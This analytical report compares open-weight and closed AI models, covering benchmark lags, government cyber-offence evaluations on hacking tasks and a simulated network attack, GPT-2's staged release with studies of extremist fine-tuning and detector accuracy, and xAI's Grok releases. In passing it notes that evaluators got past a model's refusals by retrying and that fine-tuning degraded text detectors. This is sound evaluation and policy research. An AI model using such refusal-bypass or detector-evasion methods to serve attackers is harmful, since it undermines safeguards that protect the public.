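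But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on these tests. It scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, compared with 74% and 44% for V4 Pro, and both scored 32% on the hacking challenges. OpenAI may also have trained its small model for the popular tests, or PortBench may require an ability that cheaper models lack. Either way, a large drop from SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench does not show that open-weight developers behave differently from closed ones.

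Public cyber tests point to a real difference in skill. In CAISI's December evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On SMT, Kimi was slightly ahead, with 93% to 92%. Both tests are public, so publication alone cannot explain why Kimi was level on one and more than 30 points behind on the other. In the WeirdML analysis, the longest lag was in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the lag could come from the subject matter, the secrecy of the tests, or both.

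CAISI's weighting also makes the overall score depend on the choice of domains. Each domain counts for a fifth of the score, split equally among its tests. In the nine-test table, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges are each the only test in their domain, and PortBench is one of two. These are the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, and together they would carry half the weight.

A simple average shows how much this can matter. V4 Pro is about two-thirds of a point ahead of Opus 4.6 on the other six tests, but 5 points behind when all nine tests count equally and 8 points behind when the five domains count equally. CAISI's statistical fit is more refined than an average of percentages, but it also has to weight each skill. Weighting the domains equally is reasonable, but no more correct than giving coding or mathematics a larger share.

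A private version of a public benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If V4 Pro scored much lower on the private version than on the public one and closed models did not, the likely cause would be training for the test. PortBench is too different from SWE-Bench Verified to be used for this comparison.

### How much the counting rule adds

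Epoch's scores can also give a gap of about eight months. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, was about five months behind, counting from the day Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to outscore it. But Kimi K2.6 also scored just above GPT-5, which was eight months old by then. Measuring the gap from a model that Kimi K2.6 has matched, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, can therefore give eight months if GPT-5 is the model chosen.

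The same thing happens on a single private test. In a discussion of the WeirdML analysis, a commenter worked out that adding V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 to the data would mean it crossed several thresholds at once. Closed models had first crossed the higher ones in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro, and the lower ones eight or nine months before it. One of the maintainers agreed, but preferred not to mix CAISI's results with the foundation's own because the test conditions differ.

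The rule can therefore account for about three months of the difference between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates. The choice of tests also changes the lag, even under similar rules. According to yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### CAISI's later results

CAISI's next general estimate after the one for V4 Pro was its GLM-5.2 assessment, dated 8 July 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, less than two months after V4 Pro. CAISI considers it equal to a US model from December 2025, four months after GPT-5. The lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six.

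The individual scores show much less progress. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of SWE-Bench Verified and V4 Pro 74%. GLM-5.2 scored about two points lower on PortBench, well within the margin of error, and one point higher on both science tests. Its clearest gain was on the hacking challenges, where it scored 39% against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro. CAISI had also changed the tests, and the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most points. V4 Pro might well have looked less than eight months behind on the July tests, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag shrank.

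Later that month, the two governments' testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only cyber skills and gave no lag in months. By November, the US centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the government might alter or suppress findings. These events leave outsiders without a regular official series to compare with Epoch's, but they came after the V4 Pro evaluation and do not discredit it. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) projects a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, based on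 export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

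## The cyber lag measured on GLM-5.2

For anyone preparing for cyberattacks, a general lag is a poor substitute for one measured on hacking tasks. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in overall ability but only four months behind on cyber, where it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI instead estimates a longer lag on its cyber index than on its general one. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of months therefore won't convert a general lag into a cyber lag.

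In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of the cyber lag. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The two kinds of test AISI used gave different results.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking faulty encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a human would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task, with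 up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and its score is its average success rate. AISI has 96 such tasks but used these 70 so that it could compare the results with its older ones.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's main example is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The model starts with a foothold in the network and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and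 averaged the number of steps it completed.

Small differences in reliability compound over such a chain. A model with a 98% chance of completing each step has a 52% chance of completing all 32 in a row, while a model with a 95% chance per step has only a 19% chance. These figures are only an illustration, since a model in the range can retry a failed step, but they show how two models with nearly equal scores on short tasks can perform very differently in a long attack.

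The range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes it may still fail against a well-guarded company. This affects the lag less than it affects the scores, because the open-weight and closed models attack the same undefended network. The lag could still be different on a defended network if one of them were better at avoiding detection.

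### Four months on short tasks, almost seven on the range

| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to the two closed models at all four difficulty levels. The match at the expert level is approximate, because that level has only eight tasks and each is worth 12.5 percentage points. The token limit seems to matter less, since the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each.

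That check mattered because a larger token budget can make a model appear much more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a hacking task each model could handle. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months. Task length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so by this measure the best open models could handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

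On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5.

V4 Pro got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the best closed models of its time on cyber. V4 Pro's lag on the range must therefore be more than seven months, longer than the four to seven months AISI gives as its main result. That result does hold for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber when AISI ran its tests.

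AISI says the gap has narrowed. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. The new lags on short tasks, four and five months, are below that range, but GLM-5.2's lag on The Last Ones is within it. The evidence for a narrower gap therefore comes mainly from short tasks, and from only two models.

### Why the range is weaker evidence

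AISI gives the range less weight because it has only a few ranges, compared with 70 short tasks. Results on its other ranges were broadly similar, though. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of its plan after hours of work.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, supports the second explanation. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was comparable in technical depth to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, while the three closed models did better. It often completed the first stage and then failed to build on it. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 lagged mainly in sustained execution rather than in the sophistication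 of its techniques.

A score of zero can't be converted into a lag. Two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, also scored zero on CyScenarioBench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Earlier evidence also suggested that open models fall further behind on long tasks. Using outside data, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open models took four months to match closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and at most eight months on METR's measure of task length. AISI suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers might put more effort into popular benchmarks. The second explanation does not fit Irregular's findings well, because GLM-5.2 did best on Irregular's own short tasks. The longer lag on long attacks is probably real, but a few ranges are too little evidence to say whether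 it is six months or nine.

The range also measures only what a model can do unaided. A skilled attacker could complete step 12 by hand and then let GLM-5.2 continue. For that attacker, the lag on short tasks may be more relevant.

### How more effort could change the result

AISI thinks its setup probably understates the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to bring them out fully. If an attacker fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, for example, and it then matched a newer closed model, the true lag would be shorter than four months.

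The effect on the lag is uncertain, though, because AISI may also have underestimated the closed models' abilities. Its Trends Report says that AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and does not always build custom agent software for them. If this extra work improved both kinds of model equally, the lag would hardly change. But attackers can fine-tune only open-weight models without the developer's permission, so they are more likely to do this work on those models.

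Refusals made little difference. V4 Pro sometimes refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

A lag measured in months also leaves out the lower cost of open-weight models. At advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro usually failed by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

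### The jumps of April 2026

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will make similar jumps. The four-month lag is how long open-weight models took to catch up with Opus 4.6. In July, nobody yet knew how long they would take to catch up with Mythos Preview.

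Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). If open-weight models continued along the old trend, four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview after roughly 11 to 14 months. They might match it sooner, since their developers can learn from a rival's success or train on its models' outputs. It could also take longer if the jump depended on computing power that those developers cannot afford.

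The lag gives defenders time to prepare only if they can use the best closed models in the meantime, and sometimes they can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that when commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

### What CAISI and Epoch AI did differently

CAISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's result on short tasks, although CAISI used different tests. One was CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking challenges it had given V4 Pro. The other was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 capabilities per flaw, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code.

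GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and 39% on the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and 71%. Opus 4.8, another closed model, scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but only 48% on the challenges. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models therefore depends heavily on the test and on which of those models it is compared with. CAISI combined both tests with two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench, in a statistical fit separate from the one it used for overall ability.

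CAISI considers GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 but omits Opus 4.6 from its table of scores. In May, CAISI reported that Opus 4.6 scored 46% on the hacking challenges, seven points above GLM-5.2's later score. Scores on this test have a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain much of the difference. But CAISI bases the similarity on a combined scale, so GLM-5.2 may still be somewhat weaker on this test.

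CAISI turned off the closed models' filters for the ability tests, so the filters did not affect the comparison. It left trained refusals in place in every model. These probably did not affect GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model never refused in a separate check on ten of those tasks. It did refuse most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, so a test with blunter wording might have underrated its ability. CAISI's results support AISI's finding of a four-month lag on short tasks, but its cyber tests did not include a cyber range, so they provide no evidence about the longer lag in long attacks.

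On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. It found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Unlike the two government bodies, Epoch AI built its index from results that others had published. It said in June that it had collected about fifteen benchmarks from public leaderboards, developers' reports and charts, then combined them using a version of the method behind its general index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. The index is therefore broader than either government's tests, but its results come from different setups. A model gets one attempt on some benchmarks but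 16 on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where it needs to succeed only once. Some tests also belong to closed-model developers, so an open-weight model gets no score on them unless a competitor chooses to test it.

The estimates are not fully independent either. The June version of Epoch's index included all four levels of AISI's short tasks and The Last Ones, along with ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which CAISI also used. If AISI's tests favoured closed models, part of that error would carry over to Epoch's index.

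The estimated lag was four months in June and six to seven months in October, but this does not show that open-weight models fell further behind. The index mixes short tasks with long attacks, on which AISI had already found a lag of almost seven months. The interpretation also depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Counting back from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, leads to January or February 2026, around the release of Opus 4.6, which would make GLM-5.3 hardly better at cyber than CAISI had found GLM-5.2 to be. Counting back from 16 October leads to March or April, around the jump to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then be better than GLM-5.2, and about two months of the lag would be time that had passed since GLM-5.3 was announced.

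### Finding flaws, exploiting them and defending against them

A cyber lag averages over different skills. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it, and its index mostly measures building attacks. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, the lag could be shorter for finding flaws than for building attacks, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

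Whether an open-weight model appears to lag can depend on the benchmark. In Z.ai's own results, as Axios reported, GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench. A win on CyberGym is weak evidence that an open-weight model has caught up, because Epoch had already judged the benchmark nearly saturated, with the best models close to the maximum score.

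Open-weight models may also not trail closed ones in some defensive work. In Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) gave models more than the benchmark's usual 70 messages. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Grok 4.6 scored 0.71 at $28 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. Each model tried each of the 50 tasks only once, so these small differences do not establish a ranking. In another run, GLM-5.3-flash would have come third, behind Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, but two of the top three would still have been open-weight models. The price difference is much larger than any plausible error.

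A model that trails the best closed one can already be dangerous. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

### Biology and chemistry

No one appears to have published a comparable lag for biology or chemistry, measured in months with a stated counting rule. AISI says that its study covers only cyber and does not support conclusions about other abilities.

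AISI tests models in both sciences. Its Trends Report describes questions on experiment design, tasks in writing laboratory protocols, and tests of whether models can help troubleshoot experiments. But its comparison of open and closed models uses general data from Artificial Analysis and METR instead of these tests.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models and less often than other Chinese ones. A model that refuses less is easier to misuse, but it is not necessarily more capable. CAISI's general science tests include biology and chemistry questions, and on one of these tests, GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8. Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for measuring a lag, and answering exam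 questions is a different skill from guiding someone through dangerous laboratory work.

The closest thing to an estimate comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. "A few months" is too vague to compare with AISI's figures, and it covers cyber and biology together.

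Using the cyber lag to estimate the lag in biology is risky because developers can improve a model's cyber skills without improving its biology skills. Axios reports that Chinese companies are fine-tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks, which could shorten the cyber lag without changing the biology lag.

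## GPT-2 and the first staged release of weights

The lags measured so far are for developers catching up with someone else's closed model. OpenAI instead opened its own model, GPT-2, publishing the weights in 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a prompt, it could write several coherent paragraphs, which surprised many people at the time, but it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

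OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion weights. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

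The first published version had 124 million weights. OpenAI added a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It published the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. OpenAI called this a staged release, intended to let it see what people did with a smaller model before it published a larger one. Its early posts give the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, but these are the same models.

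OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. The delay has to be counted from the announcement because OpenAI did not offer the full model to the public as a hosted service before publishing it.

### How credible readers found the text

While the full model was closed, OpenAI shared it with outside researchers. Some received the model after signing a legal agreement, and others could only generate text with it through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the researchers' results alongside OpenAI's own tests.

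In their first test, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each version, and hand-picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles.

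In October, Kreps and McCain reported a second study using stories that no one had hand-picked, which is closer to how a spammer would work. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean ship. For each version, 200 online workers read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model.

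The last increase was not statistically significant, though the full model got slightly more perfect scores, 19 out of 200 compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Many readers could not follow the logic of the story they read, and some suspected fake news, but none of them wrote that a machine might be the author.

The study gives only a rough ranking, because it covered a single news topic and the researchers tested the versions one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random. OpenAI nevertheless treated the small final increase as a reason to publish, because the full model seemed to add little to what the 774-million version already made possible. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, had come with that version, which OpenAI published in August. The reasoning is sound for one release, but a developer that compares each model only with its own last release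 can add a large total risk through many small increases.

### How well detectors worked

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. Its best detector was RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, which OpenAI trained further on human and GPT-2 writing. It was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. Half the test passages came from GPT-2 and half from web pages, so guessing would have been right half the time.

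Text from larger models and fine-tuned ones was harder to detect. A simpler detector, based on how often words and pairs of words occur, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% of the time on text from the full version. A third method, which used GPT-2's own word probabilities, was 83–85% accurate on ordinary GPT-2 text but 76% accurate after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

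A detector that is 95% accurate would be of little use on a social network. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both machine and human posts. It would flag 95 machine posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine posts and ten human ones. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

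In the tests, detectors trained on text from larger versions of GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller ones, but less well the other way around. Defenders therefore needed samples from the full model, and OpenAI had published a large set of them in May, six months before it released the weights. For fine-tuned models, published samples were a poor substitute for the weights, because defenders without the weights could not generate new examples of what an attacker might produce.

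### What fine-tuning on extremist material showed

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each ideology. They then generated about 50 samples from each copy and checked whether the vocabulary and themes matched that ideology.

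The samples mostly reflected the ideology of each copy's sources. Each copy quickly picked up its sources' specialized vocabulary, and a program that sorted the samples by topic clearly separated the ideologies. The copies made some mistakes, and one produced several lines arguing against its own side, apparently because its source text had set out an opponent's case in order to refute it.

Fine-tuning also sharply reduced the accuracy of a detector built for GROVER, another text generator. The detector still almost never mistook human writing for machine-generated text, so the researchers argued that even a few flagged posts from one network would be grounds for suspicion.

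This work showed that adaptation was possible, but it did not measure whether the text would persuade or recruit anyone. A survey of human readers was still being planned. The Middlebury report also does not give the fine-tuned model's size, so the researchers may have used a version that was already public.

### An early as-if-open test

These studies were early as-if-open tests, done years before OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Outside researchers examined a closed model, and some fine-tuned GPT-2 as anyone with the weights could. They had no safeguards to remove, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests.

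OpenAI later published the same model that its partners had tested, so the results on credibility and detection applied directly to the public weights. How people would use the model remained uncertain, because a few small teams had tried only a handful of adaptations, and thousands of users could try many more after publication.

OpenAI also required the partners testing the model to send it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and it could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

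### How soon others caught up

OpenAI had not forecast how long its lead would last. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, and said that withholding the weights would initially limit how many could do so. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI had been unsure whether, or how quickly, other labs would publish similar systems.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, made an outside estimate of the money and time needed to copy GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or up to $100,000 with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

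In June, Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had made a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. He reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that it took about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money, and that Google donated most of the computing power. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers.

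His model was also much weaker than GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, Leahy compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word is, on average, as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely words. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model 43.79. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they scored 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy doubted that his model generated text even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which had about a twelfth as many weights.

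In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version between OpenAI's August and November releases. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. That was the low end of Howard's estimate. The students had no previous experience with language models, but they reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. If their model truly matched GPT-2, catching up took roughly six to nine months.

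Other groups had caught up earlier without publishing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. GROVER's developers and Hugging Face also held back their largest models. Because several capable groups chose not to publish, a comparable model took longer to become public than to build.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 kept falling. By May 2024, training the smallest version on rented hardware took 90 minutes and cost $20, according to Willison's *28th May 2024* (2024).

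### Feared harms and observed harms

OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to have little technical skill. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

| Harm feared in February | Evidence by November |
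|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Readers often found the text credible, but OpenAI found no large-scale misuse |
| Impersonating people online | None of the four research partners was studying this |
| Abusive or faked posts | Fine-tuned models imitated extremist writing, and developers built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, but OpenAI found no large-scale misuse |
| Spam and phishing | People discussed it on forums, but OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code for it |

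This evidence has two large gaps. Governments and skilled criminal groups do not plan their work on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not rule out misuse by them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also mostly took place while only the smaller versions were public, so it could not show what people would do with the full model.

In 2024, Jack Clark, who had co-written the February announcement, looked back on it and concluded that it is hard to predict how severe the effects of a new technology will be (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

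### Needless delay or cheap trial

Critics objected immediately. In February posts collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl said withholding the model had unnecessarily inflated its importance. OpenAI contributed to the alarm. According to The Next Web, its representatives said they were concerned about text generators in general rather than GPT-2 specifically, but its email to journalists had covered both, and many headlines treated GPT-2 itself as too dangerous to release.

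A better argument against the delay is that it could not stop the most capable attackers. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on disinformation, and such a government could train its own copy of the model. Solaiman and colleagues largely agreed, writing that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills. OpenAI's monitoring had found little ability to cause harm among these attackers. The delay also kept the full model from small research groups that might have worked on defences.

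Howard still saw a benefit in a few months' warning, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if developers consider how people might misuse their models. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its staged release to give developers of more powerful models a complete test case to learn from.

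The trial influenced others, including the makers of GROVER and the software company Salesforce, which published an analysis of social effects alongside its own large model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that some researchers still recommended staged release, though she had a stake in the method as first author of OpenAI's report. She also described how it can fail, as in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and the weights leaked 12 days later.

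The staged release is easier to defend as a trial with few drawbacks than as a way of preventing harm. The delay lasted less than nine months, and OpenAI used it to get outside tests of the full model and a detector that it could publish with the weights. One drawback outlasted the delay, because OpenAI never released the training data or training code. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), researchers came to rely on the dataset that Brown students had built as a replacement.

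OpenAI also set no clear rule for stopping the release. In August, it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but it did not say what finding would be enough to do so. By November, it knew that readers found the text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors were not accurate enough to work alone. It still published the full model's weights, partly because it had seen little misuse and the full model seemed only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version.

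## Grok and other models opened after they were superseded

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, instead ties publication to its product cycle. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it planned to open earlier Grok models once the newest one was fully mature, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. By then, other developers may have published something better, in which case opening the old model adds little to what anyone can already download.

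xAI has published weights for Grok-1 and Grok 2. Musk has also promised those of Grok 3, but they do not appear to have followed.

### Grok-1: the base model without the chatbot

RTTNews' *Elon Musk's XAI Open Releases Grok-1 Architecture* reports that Musk unveiled the Grok chatbot in November 2023. xAI released the Grok-1 weights about four and a half months later, on 17 March 2024. But xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes them as the raw base model from the end of pre-training in October 2023, before any training for dialogue. The released model was therefore different from the one behind the chatbot, whose weights xAI did not publish.

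The Decoder's *Grok-1 is now available as Open Source* (2024) pointed out that Grok-1 had probably had little or no safety training, because xAI had not tuned it with human feedback. Someone with harmful aims would not have needed to remove refusals, but would first have had to train the model to follow instructions.

Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights. Each layer contains eight blocks, called experts, and the model uses only two of them for each fragment of text. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the computer has to keep all eight loaded. The files in xAI's *grok-1* repository take up 318 gigabytes, about one byte per weight, which is far more than a single graphics processor could hold.

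xAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell products based on it. The release left out the training data. Musk's motive was partly his quarrel with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Verdict quotes his complaint that it had become a "closed-source, maximum-profit company". Grok-1 was also barely out of date, since xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, later the same month.

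### Grok 2: about a year of hosted use

Musk announced the second release in August 2025, and Geek News Central reported it on the 24th in *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025). He called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as "our best model last year", a remark quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. In the model card, *Grok 2*, xAI calls it Grok 2 and describes it only as a model it trained and used in 2024.

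The release delay is uncertain because of the two names. Epoch AI dates the first publication of Grok-2 to 13 August 2024 and lists an updated version from 12 December. The delay to 24 August 2025 is 376 days from the original model and 255 days from the update. Musk's "2.5" suggests the later version, but this can't be confirmed from the model card. The delay is therefore about a year for the model family, though it may be about eight months for these particular weights.

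Either way, xAI was slower than Musk had expected. In February 2025, he thought Grok 3 would be mature in a few months. xAI released the Grok 2 weights six months after launching Grok 3, when Grok 4 was already out.

The Grok 2 download is 42 files totalling about 500 gigabytes. Running the model requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to its model card. At that minimum, the eight hold little more than 320 gigabytes in total, so the model's roughly 270 billion weights fit only if the software compresses them to about one byte each. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* concluded that the release was mainly for organisations and developers with powerful hardware.

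Grok 2's licence is much stricter than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights*, research and non-commercial use is free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines. Nobody may use Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models, and anyone who passes the model on must include the words "Powered by xAI". The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open such releases are, found only the finished weights, with no training code, data or base model. For Grok-1, xAI had released the base model but not the chatbot.

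These terms restrict companies that obey licences but don't stop a criminal who has the files, so the stricter licence reduces the benefits of the release more than its risks.

### The Grok 3 promise

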